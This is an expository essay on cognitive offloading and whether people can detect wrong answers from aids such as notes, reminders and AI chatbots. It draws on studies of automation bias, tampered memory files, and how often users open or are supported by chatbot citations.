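# Checking a stored fact and checking a machine's reasoning: can users tell when an aid is wrong?

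## What is being checked when someone relies on an aid?

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it broadly enough to include both tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A reminder gives an answer that could be false, whereas tilting the head does not. Most of the things people now offload to also give answers, such as a date, a number, a diagnosis or a piece of advice, and the person has to decide whether to rely on them.

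An aid is anything that takes over work for a person. Some aids are external stores, such as files, notebooks and calendars, which keep information for later retrieval. They return stored facts, which are pieces of information that someone recorded earlier and that come back unchanged, so a person can compare them with a record or source. Other aids produce inferences, which are conclusions drawn from premises, such as explanations, diagnoses, forecasts and recommendations. A single device can do both. For example, a phone can store the time of a dental appointment and estimate when its owner should leave the house.

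Earlier tools stored information and did calculations, but people still composed their own thoughts. Generative AI can compose too, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives this as a reason its effects might differ from those of older tools. But the distinction between stored facts and inferences doesn't exactly match the one between old and new technology. A pocket calculator works out its answer, so its output is an inference by the definition above, yet hardly anyone worries about it.

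### Choosing an aid, then accepting its answer

The philosopher Arango-Muñoz (2013), in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, names two decisions that a person makes when using an aid. The first, the selection problem, is whether to do a task in the head or use the aid. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review of research on offloaded memory, opens with the example of a shopper who can write a list or rely on memory for the ingredients of a recipe. The shopper has no answer to check yet, and can only guess how well memory and the list would each work.

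The endorsement problem comes later, when a person has an answer and must decide whether to accept it. In Arango-Muñoz's example, someone retrieves "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from memory but decides not to believe it. The same problem arises with external stores, as when someone sees a dentist appointment in their calendar for three o'clock on a Sunday and suspects they mistyped it.

Arango-Muñoz thinks people settle both problems largely by feel. Someone asked "What is the capital of Spain?" often feels able to answer before the answer comes to mind, and feels confident or uneasy about it once it does. This account grew out of research on people's own memories, and it is much less clear whether a feeling of rightness is at all related to the quality of a machine's recommendation.

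Michaelian had already described the endorsement problem in *Metacognition and Endorsement* (2012). Arango-Muñoz asks how a person decides what to accept, regardless of whether the resulting belief is justified, while Michaelian asks how beliefs taken from imperfect sources can be justified. In Michaelian's answer, one part of belief formation produces information and another accepts or rejects it, so the reliability of the resulting beliefs depends on both.

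A little arithmetic shows how. Let r be the share of an aid's answers that are right. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong answers that the user flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers that the user flags as wrong. Put in these terms, Michaelian's formula for the share of accepted answers that are right is

r(1 − f) / ( r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − d) ).

Suppose an aid gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A user with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% accepts 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 98% of the accepted answers are right. If the detection rate falls to 5%, the user accepts the same 855 right answers but 95 wrong ones, and only 90% are right. The user would have had the same accuracy by accepting everything, and would have kept the 45 right answers that were rejected. Whenever the detection rate equals the false-alarm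 rate, checking does not improve the accuracy of the answers the user accepts.

People don't necessarily need to check every answer. Michaelian points out that when a source is nearly always right, accepting its answers automatically is enough to make the resulting beliefs reliable. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an aid, which is narrower than accepting any answer without checking it.

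Michaelian lists both memory and inference as imperfect sources, and the same formula applies to both. If a wrong inference is harder to catch than a wrong stored fact, the formula can reflect that only through the values of d and f.

### Two questions about a box of ibuprofen

A person with asthma and mild kidney disease has a headache and a box of 200 mg ibuprofen tablets. They ask an aid for the maximum daily dose printed on the leaflet, then whether they should take the tablets at all, given their asthma and kidney disease. Using an aid for health questions is not unusual. In a June 2026 survey of US adults, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said they had used AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% said they had used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

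Checking the dose takes a minute. A British leaflet for such tablets, emc's *Ibuprofen 200 mg Tablets (P)*, gives a limit of six tablets, or 1,200 mg, in 24 hours for anyone aged 12 or over. The person finds that line in the section on how to take the tablets and compares the numbers. This takes no knowledge of medicine, though the check can go wrong if the leaflet is for another product or strength.

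The leaflet also helps partly with the recommendation. It lists asthma and kidney problems as reasons to talk to a doctor, pharmacist or nurse first. But it also says people should not take the tablets if they have severe kidney problems, "breathing difficulties" or asthma that got worse after earlier use of ibuprofen, aspirin or similar medicines. The reader therefore has to judge whether the kidney disease is severe and whether well-controlled asthma counts as a breathing difficulty. High blood pressure is even harder to judge, because the leaflet lists it both as a reason not to take the tablets and as something to discuss with a doctor.

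The lists cover weakened kidneys and asthma separately, and no entry covers a person who has both. Suppose the aid answers that a low dose for a day or two is fine. To confirm that, the person would need to know what ibuprofen does to a weakened kidney over two days, how likely their asthma is to react, and what else would treat the headache. That is most of what a pharmacist would use to answer the question from scratch.

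Readers could still catch some wrong answers with a quick look at the leaflet, such as a flat "yes, no need to ask anyone," which contradicts it. But they can't use the leaflet to tell a well-reasoned "yes, briefly" from a badly reasoned one. For that, the leaflet refers them to a professional, who has the skill to check the recommendation for them.

### Two comparisons under one name

The gap between those two checks could be called "verification asymmetry", but AI research usually uses that term to compare solving a problem with checking a solution to the same problem. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and almost none to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) extends the idea to web research, where finding an obscure video game may take a long search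 but confirming its release year does not. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research done largely by AI agents, uses the term for the opposite situation, in which auditing a machine-made experiment for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building it.

The relevant comparison for offloading is between how hard it is to check a stored fact and how hard it is to check an inference.

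The ibuprofen case shows that the two comparisons are independent. To check the dose, the person reads the leaflet, which is also how they would have found the dose without an aid. Checking takes as much effort as solving, so there is no asymmetry in the AI researchers' sense, yet the check is easy. Checking the recommendation also takes about as much effort as solving, but both are hard. Comparing solving with checking therefore doesn't show that the recommendation is much harder to check than the dose.

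Stored facts tend to be easier to check than inferences, but there are exceptions in both directions. A finished sudoku is an inference, and a child can check it. A phone number written down during a call is a stored fact, but if the caller never rings again, there is no other record to check it against.

### Why a wrong answer survives

A user may accept a wrong answer for at least three different reasons, which call for different remedies, so we shouldn't simply assume the user was lazy or too trusting.

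The user may be unable to check. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this point about operators of industrial plants. A company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decisions involved, and then asks a human to monitor those decisions. The operator has no standard for accepting one decision and refusing another, and Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task". Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, finds the same problem in university mathematics, where deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible takes essentially the competence needed to write the proof, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The ability to check depends on the person. A pharmacist may easily check the recommendation about ibuprofen that the patient cannot.

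In other cases, the user could check the aid but does not. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi studied medical students prescribing electronically with and without software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. The students could open drug references at any time, but they verified less when they had the software. They consulted the references less even when the software was wrong, according to *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a summary on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. In those cases, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors.

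The third possibility is that the user checks and misses the error. The best evidence for this is in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Engineering students learned to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and in the first experiment 18 students followed it. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

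Students who caught the error spent much longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student's decision and asked what they had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis, six after incomplete checks and five after complete ones. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been far below normal. The numbers are small, but the computer logs rule out the explanation that these five never looked at the readings.

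None of the three explanations fits the fifth student, who saw the contradiction and could describe it, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Such deference is possible, though it accounts for one error in 11 here.

The students' training and the clear readings made inability an unlikely cause, so the experiments mostly isolate the other two. Outside the laboratory, all three causes can operate at once, and the detection rate, d, combines their effects. If nobody flags a wrong answer without checking it, d is the product of three shares: how often users are able to check, how often able users do check, and how often their checks find the error. Shares of 90%, 50% and 80% give a detection rate of 36%, as do many other combinations.

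A person can almost always check the dose an aid gives, as long as the leaflet is in the box. They may still not bother, or may read "6" and not notice that the aid wrote "8", but taking more care reduces those failures. A patient without medical training may be unable to spot any but the crudest mistakes in the aid's recommendation, and then taking more care helps very little.

How much less often do people catch a wrong inference than a wrong stored fact, and when does the difference disappear? Some models of offloading assume that people know how reliable their aids are. If the difference is large, can those models still explain when people rely on their aids?

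## What do models of memory offloading assume about reliability?

Much of the research on offloading concerns how people choose between remembering something and writing it down, saving it or setting a reminder. Risko and Gilbert's 2016 review offered a model of that choice, and many later researchers have built on it. The model is metacognitive, meaning that it is based on how people monitor and control their own thinking.

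Suppose someone has to phone the bank at four o'clock. They judge how likely they are to remember without help. They also judge the alternative, such as a phone alarm, by whether it will go off, whether they will hear it, and how much trouble it is to set. Then they pick whichever looks better. Whether they make the call or miss it affects their judgements next time. The model therefore includes the alarm's reliability only as the person's belief about it, so someone who wrongly thinks the alarm is unreliable will act as if it were.

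Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, distinguish between metacognitive beliefs, which are general and lasting ("I have a poor memory"), and metacognitive experiences, which come from the task at hand, such as noticing that you are forgetting a list. To find out whether beliefs alone change behaviour, they gave students false scores on three memory tests. They told one group that it had done worse than about 80% of other students and another that it had done better than about 80%, and gave a third group no scores. All 159 students then copied a pattern of coloured squares, and could look back at the original as often as they liked. The false scores changed what students believed about their memories, but the groups looked back about equally often. Even so, students given low scores were more likely than those given high scores to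 say they had relied on looking back.

Feedback on the task itself does seem to affect how much people rely on reminders. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describe an experiment in which participants practised a memory task and performed equally well, but some then read "Well done" and others "Room for improvement". Those who became more confident then relied less on reminders. Grinschgl and colleagues suspect that experience of a task influences people more than general beliefs do, though they note that looking back at a pattern may simply differ from planning ahead with a reminder. If experience matters more, an aid's errors will change how much people use it only when people experience them as errors.

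### When is a hint worth paying for?

In the four experiments of *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants learned pairs of words. In the first three experiments they could save up to half of the pairs on a computer, and in the fourth the computer saved them all. Later they saw the first word of a pair and had to type its partner. On half of the trials they could ask for a hint, which showed the first two letters of the answer if the computer had saved the pair. They gained 20 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 3 for asking for a hint.

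Let p be a person's chance of recalling the word unaided, and h the amount by which they believe a hint would raise that chance. Without a hint they can expect to score

20p − 20(1 − p),

and with a hint

20(p + h) − 20(1 − p − h) − 3.

Asking therefore changes the expected score by 40h − 3. It raises the expected score when h is above 0.075, meaning that the hint raises the chance of a right answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. The model uses the believed boost to predict whether people ask and a separate actual boost to predict how well they then do, so people in the model can be wrong about the aid.

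Hu and colleagues compared versions of a model in which the boost people expected from a hint stayed the same, rose or fell as memory got stronger. The version in which it fell fitted best, so people thought a hint would help most when they were least sure of the word. They asked for one when their chance of recalling the word dropped below a cut-off. In the three experiments that measured confidence, less confident people also asked more often than others whose memory was equally good.

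People's beliefs about how much hints helped matched the actual benefit only loosely. In the first experiment, by the model's estimates, hints raised recall by about 65 percentage points for easy pairs, whose words were related, and by 16 points for hard pairs. When their memory for both kinds of pair was equally strong, people were more willing to ask for hints on the easy ones. In the last experiment, hints again helped far more with easy pairs (about 50 points, compared with 20 for hard pairs), but people's beliefs about the benefit no longer differed between the two.

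Hu and colleagues call the model Bayesian because they used Bayesian statistics to estimate its quantities from people's answers. They did not model people as revising their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Participants saw after every answer whether it was right, so they could have learned from this feedback, but nothing in the model makes a useless hint lower the value that someone puts on the next one.

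The model also assumes that people judge p correctly and that a hint never does harm. Harm was unlikely in these experiments because the letters always came from the right word, but an aid that supplies whole answers can be wrong. Suppose it is right with probability r and the user accepts whatever it gives. The boost is then r − p, which can be negative. Under the same scoring, asking raises the user's expected score only when p is below r − 0.075, so the user needs a good estimate of r to decide when to ask. Someone who believes the aid is right 90% of the time will ask whenever their own chance is under 82.5%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, a person with a 75% chance of knowing the answer loses an average of 9 points by asking.

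### Does use follow reliability?

Weis and Wiese (2019), in *Using Tools to Help Us Think*, tested this with a task in which participants saw two objects at different angles and judged whether they were identical or mirror images. Participants could rotate one object in their minds or turn a knob that rotated it on the screen. *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (2025) also uses this kind of task. Weis and Wiese varied how reliably the knob worked and, separately, what they told participants about its reliability. People used the knob more when it worked better and less when the instructions understated its reliability.

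*Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) examined how people use the mental capacity that an aid frees up. According to the summary in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (2025), saving one list of words on a computer reduced its interference with learning the next. The benefit disappeared when participants had reason to think that saving was unreliable. Presumably they kept trying to remember the first list in case the computer lost it.

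Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, measured more directly whether people keep something in mind while they wait for a reminder. Their 320 students sorted strings of letters into words and non-words. The students also had to watch for certain words and, when they saw one, press the space bar and type its partner, such as MANOR for DUNE. When reminders appeared, they showed the word pairs at the top of the screen. During a long stretch before any target word appeared, the computer paused the task four times, and the students reported whether they were thinking about the sorting, the word pairs or something else.

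In the first session, two groups expected reminders and always got them, while a third group had none. Before the second session, Dupre and Ball told one reminder group that reminders were certain to appear and the other that they had a 50% chance of appearing. They then showed reminders to about half of each group and withheld them from the rest. The table gives the results of the second session, with ranges covering the two halves of each group.

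| What students expected | Thoughts about the word pairs | Accuracy when reminders appeared | Accuracy when none appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain reminder | 13–16% | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of a reminder | 30–32% | 75% | 21% |
| No reminder | 36–45% | – | 24–29% |

Students who were sure they would get a reminder thought about the word pairs least, and they did badly when it didn't come. Dupre and Ball call this substitutive offloading and compare it to moving a file to the cloud to free up space. In duplicative offloading, people also keep a copy in their heads, and students with a 50% chance of a reminder seem to have done this more.

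The evidence on how much students thought about the word pairs is stronger than the evidence on their accuracy. When no reminders appeared, students who had counted on them scored 15%, against 29% for comparable students who had never expected any, but Dupre and Ball consider the statistical support for that gap equivocal. It's also hard to say how much of the effect came from experience. Both reminder groups had received every reminder in the first session, so the difference between them in the second came from the odds stated in the instructions. The gap between the certain group and the group without reminders opened partly because students without reminders began thinking about the word pairs more, up from 28–29% in the first session, perhaps because they had learned how easily they forgot.

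### What has to be true for reliance to match reliability

These models and experiments suggest that people will rely on an aid about as much as it deserves if four conditions hold:

- They have some estimate of how reliable the aid is.
- Experience with the aid moves that estimate towards the truth.
- The aid's failures show themselves, so that experience includes them.
- They know how well they would do without the aid.

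The experiments made it easy for participants to estimate reliability. Dupre and Ball told students the odds, and Weis and Wiese described the knob to their participants. Hardly anyone gets such a figure for a friend's advice or a piece of software, and even then it may not apply to their question.

Experience with an aid seems to help people stop thinking about a task, but being told that the aid is reliable may not be enough. In the first session of Dupre and Ball's experiment, students who expected reminders thought of the word pairs about as often as those who did not. An earlier study by Dupre and colleagues found the same in a single block of trials, even though participants had been told that the reminders would be perfectly reliable.

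The condition that failures be visible is the easiest to overlook, because these experiments almost guarantee it. In most of this research, "reliability" means that the aid is available or visibly works. People can see when a knob fails to turn a picture properly, and they discover that a file is lost when they look for it. In Dupre and Ball's experiment, the yellow words either appeared on the screen or did not, and no student saw a reminder that paired DUNE with the wrong word. Some researchers have secretly altered stored lists to see whether people notice, which is a different test from making a reminder fail to appear.

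A calendar can fail in both ways, by not sounding an alert for a dentist's appointment or by listing it on the wrong day. In either case the owner soon learns of the mistake, when the receptionist calls to ask where they are or when they arrive on the wrong day. Mistakes in advice often don't come to light like this. Someone who takes ibuprofen on an aid's bad advice may get rid of their headache and notice no harm. They would probably count that as a success for the aid, which affects any estimate of its reliability they form from experience.

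### Knowing what you can do alone

People often misjudge their own ability, and researchers have tested this condition more thoroughly than the others. Gilbert and colleagues describe a task in which participants earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided, or fewer points for each item they remember with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the items unaided earns 5.5 points per item on average. If they would remember every item with reminders, they should refuse reminders at 5 points per item and accept them at 6. Across several studies, participants chose reminders more often than this calculation justifies and tended to underestimate their own memories.

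People's confidence in their memory influences whether they set reminders, even when that confidence is mistaken. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, asked people to drag numbered circles off a screen in order and to remember to take a few of them to an unusual edge. Participants could remind themselves by moving those circles near their assigned edge at the start. Boldt and Gilbert explained this strategy to 188 people and left another 175 to work it out. In both groups, less confident people set more reminders, regardless of how good their memories were.

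Unlike some other studies, *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (Richmond et al., 2024) found that people who underrated their memories did not offload more often, whether they had to remember information or things to do. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reports that attempts to improve people's use of reminders by correcting their judgements have also had mixed results.

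Confidence doesn't explain all of the overuse of reminders. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants who had become overconfident still set more reminders than they should have. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess but didn't remove it, which suggests that people use reminders partly to avoid mental effort. Habit also matters. In another experiment, participants who had to use reminders in the first part tended to keep using them when free to stop, and those who had to rely on memory tended to keep doing so. Heavy use of an aid is therefore weak evidence that its users think it reliable, since they may just want to save effort.

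Using an aid can also make people misjudge their own ability. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 participants on whether people notice how much of their success comes from outside help. Help tended to make people overconfident, and they judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or they had to choose to use it. An aid that answers instantly and unprompted therefore seems likely to make p, the chance of succeeding alone, harder to judge.

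None of this refutes the metacognitive model as a description of behaviour, since the model predicts that people will act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. But false beliefs make it less likely that people's reliance will settle at a sensible level.

### What a checker has to go on

The models of selection explain little about what happens after an aid has given its answer, which is where Michaelian's account of endorsement becomes relevant. Michaelian shows that good checking can make up for a source that is wrong more often than right. If a source is right 40% of the time, and a checker rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, about 73% of the accepted answers are right. Michaelian also considers a checker biased towards belief, as people tend to be when they listen to someone who may be lying. If it rejects 35% of the wrong answers and 25% of the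 right ones, only about 43% of the accepted answers are right, hardly better than the 40% from accepting everything.

To do well, a checker needs some sign of which answers are wrong. Michaelian argues that people checking their own memory can use signs of how an answer was produced, such as how easily it came to mind. Even ease of recall is useful only if most of the statements a person comes across are true. Michaelian doubts that a checker could manage without any signs of how an answer was produced, because comparing each new claim with everything a person already believes would take far too much computation. People using an external aid usually see the answer but little of how it was produced.

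Michaelian expects people to check quickly and automatically most of the time, and to switch to slow, deliberate checking when their interests change or a source behaves unexpectedly. Without a reason to be careful, such as high stakes, people need a visible sign of trouble to make the switch, just as they do to learn about reliability. A wrong answer in the usual format and tone gives no such sign.

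Inferences add a complication that Michaelian mentions only in a footnote. Someone who rejects an inference's conclusion must also reject at least one of its premises. Suppose an aid concludes from a timetable, a walking time and a check-in deadline that the 5:40 train will get a traveller to the airport in time. If the traveller doubts this, they have to ask which of the three figures is wrong, or whether the aid combined them badly. A doubtful phone number is simpler to reject, because the user doesn't have to reject anything else with it.

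### Otto had already accepted what he wrote

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) described a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in his notebook and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

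Clark and Chalmers did not want to count every library book as part of its reader's mind, so they pointed to four features of Otto's use of his notebook. He consults it regularly, can get at its contents easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, and the entry is in the notebook because he did. They were less sure that this last feature was necessary for belief, but it matters a good deal for checking.

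When Otto reads "53rd Street", he has already judged the address once, perhaps with better evidence than he has now. He needs to worry only about what could have gone wrong since, such as a copying mistake, a change to the notebook, or the museum moving. Accepting the address automatically makes sense if such problems are rare. But a user who reads an aid's new inference, such as a recommendation, has not judged it before. If they accept it as automatically as Otto accepts his address, nobody on the user's side has checked it.

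This doesn't separate all stored facts from all inferences. The dose limit in a medicine leaflet is a stored fact, but the reader has usually never accepted it before. Someone who carefully works out a conclusion and writes it down can return to it a year later much as Otto returns to his address. But most experiments on memory offloading use material that participants have just studied, so when they meet it again in an external store, they're in Otto's position. They may behave differently with answers they have never seen.

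### Remembering who knows what

People offloaded mental work onto one another long before they had notebooks. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that other people can remind us of things we mean to do and lend us skills we lack. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for the way each person in a couple or team remembers some things and relies on the others for the rest. In Dupre and Ball's summary, people keep track of where information is and who is responsible for remembering it.

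Transactive memory lets people rely on answers they cannot check. Someone who knows nothing about cars can know that their sister does, and can take her word about a strange engine noise. But this requires a separate estimate of reliability for each subject, because she may be unreliable on tax. People can form these estimates from results, reputation and qualifications, all of which depend on someone having been able to tell good answers from bad ones.

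A single estimate of an aid's reliability can be far off for some kinds of question. Suppose an aid is right about opening hours 99% of the time and about tax 70% of the time, and its user asks nine questions about opening hours for every one about tax. Even if the user notices every mistake, they will find the aid right about 96% of the time overall. If they apply that figure to its tax advice, they will expect about one wrong answer in 25, when the real rate is nearly one in three.

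## Do people check the facts they store or look up?

If stored facts are easy to check, people should catch most errors in their own notes. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, secretly changed the notes of 72 students in their first experiment. Each student heard a list of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a file. The screen then went blank while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, the student wrote the words on paper, with the file in view, and rated from 0% to 100% their confidence that each word had been on the list.

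Nothing unusual happened with the first three lists. During the counting on the fourth list, a researcher at another computer typed an extra word into the file, at the start for half of the students and in the middle for the rest.

All 72 students wrote the extra word down. Their average confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle and 46% when it was at the start, compared with 89% for the words they had really heard. But 19 students, 17 of whom had the word at the start, gave it a confidence of 0%. They may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever the file contained, and there was no penalty for an extra word.

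Even after a strong hint, many students could not find the change. Risko and colleagues told them that the last list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. Of the students whose added word was in the middle of the list, 28% chose correctly, as did 53% of those whose word was at the start. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. A third of the students in the middle group wrote the added word down, were 100% confident in it, reported nothing odd and then picked the wrong word.

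The difference between positions may not mean much. Students were also less sure of the first word when it was genuine, and position made no clear difference in a later experiment with 120 students.

Risko and colleagues attribute the misses to the effects of offloading on memory and on what people expect to remember. Students who expect to have the file make less effort to remember the words, so a new word doesn't stand out much from the old ones. They also know that they remember saved material badly, so failing to recognise a word seems normal. And since files rarely change by themselves, finding a word in the file seems good evidence that it belongs there. An unfamiliar word could have warned these students that the file had changed, but they could easily assume they had forgotten it.

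In the experiment with 120 students, participants saw the words one at a time, with their file available, and judged whether each had been on the list. They rejected the inserted word about 22% of the time and genuine words about 2% of the time. If one word in a list of 20 is false, checking at these rates raises the share of accepted words that are right from 95% to only 96%. Yet the same students were good at rejecting words that had never been in their file. In a later test without the file, they accepted only 4% of completely new words.

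Accepting the inserted word also damaged their memory of the list, which was all they could have checked the word against. In the second experiment, 40 students later took a memory test without the file, and 60% said the inserted word had been on the list. They said the same of 66% of the genuine words.

These students had heard the list once and had no other copy, so they could check the file only against their own memories, which they had partly stopped using. The experiments show how readily people accept what is in their notes, but not whether they would look at a second record if they had one. The students also got the file back in under a minute, and they would probably have noticed even less after weeks or months.

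### What a warning changes

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, used the same procedure to test whether people become more careful when they have a reason to be. After the fourth list in the first experiment, 32 students saw a message that named the inserted word, said the researchers had typed it into the file and asked whether the students had noticed it. The researchers then tampered with the fifth list too. They repeated this online with 160 people, half of whom saw no message. In a third experiment, also with 160 people, they told half that they would have to recall the fourth list without the file, but then let them use it.

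The table compares the inserted word with the genuine word just before it. "Accepted" means participants judged that the word had been on the list or, in the second and third experiments, typed it when recalling the list.

| Experiment and condition | Accepted the inserted word | Accepted the genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the message | 94% | 100% |
| 1: after the message | 72% | 100% |
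| 2: before the message | 78% | 93% |
| 2: after the message | 41% | 90% |
| 2: no message, fourth list | 65% | 94% |
| 2: no message, fifth list | 58% | 88% |
| 3: expected to have the file | 66% | 94% |
| 3: expected not to have the file | 44% | 91% |

The message helped a good deal, but in the second experiment 41% of people still accepted a false word minutes after learning that someone had altered their previous list.

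Pereira and colleagues take the results as a sign that people had become better at telling the false word from genuine ones, rather than just more suspicious of everything. General suspicion should have made people reject more genuine words too, but they hardly did. In the second experiment, acceptance of genuine words fell slightly more in the group that saw no message.

But a stricter standard could produce the same pattern, a possibility Pereira and colleagues also consider. Someone who starts rejecting words that don't feel familiar will drop the inserted word first, because they typed the genuine words a minute earlier and those still feel familiar. Making everyone pick out the false word is a better test, since suspicion alone doesn't help with that. People who had seen the message picked it out 58% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had not, a difference that narrowly missed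 statistical significance. The result was clearer for people who expected to lose the file, who succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who did not. People who expected to lose the file also reported relying more on their own memories, while people who saw the message did not. Expecting to lose the file therefore seems to have improved people's ability to detect the false word, while the message may have worked partly by making people stricter.

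Some participants in the second experiment were stricter from the beginning. Those who left out the inserted word on the fourth list had accepted only 80% of the genuine words on the first three, compared with 93% for everyone else. They left out the inserted word partly because they accepted fewer words in general.

Warnings in everyday software are much vaguer than this message. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false statements from chatbots and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited.

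### Facts that a model writes

A file returns what someone put in it, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned from its training text. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the model may give the right year without having looked it up, or the wrong year in an equally confident sentence. Neither answer is strictly a stored fact, because the model did not retrieve it unchanged from a record. But the user can check it like one, by finding a record of when the bridge opened.

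Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which brings them closer to retrieval. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes their answers as a mixture of search results and what the model had already learned. In the real conversations included in its analysis, ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages that its searches returned. A sentence with no citation may come from one of the uncited pages or from no page.

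When a model can't answer a question correctly, it may respond "I don't know" or give a wrong answer, which users then have to detect themselves. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 60% of the other 40 and responds "I don't know" to the rest, 24 of its 84 answers are wrong, or about 29%. If the second gives wrong answers to only 5% of the other 40, two of its 62 answers are wrong, or about 3%. The second model's users have far fewer errors to find, even though both models can answer the same number of questions.

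### How often do people open the sources?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and places above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to these pages, although citations should make checking easy by putting the record one click away.

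Users shown a summary could also have checked it against the ordinary search results, but they clicked on those in only 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. Chapekis and colleagues still found these gaps after adjusting for the length and form of the query and for differences between people, but browsing records alone can't show that the summaries caused them.

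The 1% figure is a rough measure of checking. It covers only the first three sources in each summary, and Chapekis and colleagues collected the summaries in April, so some may differ from the ones people saw. More importantly, many searches are about things that hardly matter, and people may already have known enough to see that the answer was right.

People open few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems but didn't mention the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12% of them and held the cursor over about 22%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but they are consistent with the browsing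 data.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded checking in the most detail, in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half of the time. The answers included working links, and a button below them opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited.

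On each question, between 36% and 38% of participants opened no other page. Most of the variation was between people. Eighty-two participants visited at least one ordinary website for every question, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. There was no detectable difference in how often participants checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

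Those who did look elsewhere preferred to run their own searches, and the chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Counting clicks on citations would therefore have missed nearly all of the checking in this experiment, and it may miss some in the browsing data too.

Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason. Accuracy depended far more on whether the chatbot was right. When it was, the odds of choosing the right option were about eight times as high, other things being equal.

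These participants probably checked more than people do at home. They had agreed to install software that tracked them, they could earn a small bonus, and they had a search button in front of them. The questions were also unusually hard.

### Do the sources support the claims?

A reader who opens a cited page may not find the claim there. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

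More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5.4 use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of its claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and were on topic, so someone who only glanced at the cited pages would not have noticed the decline.

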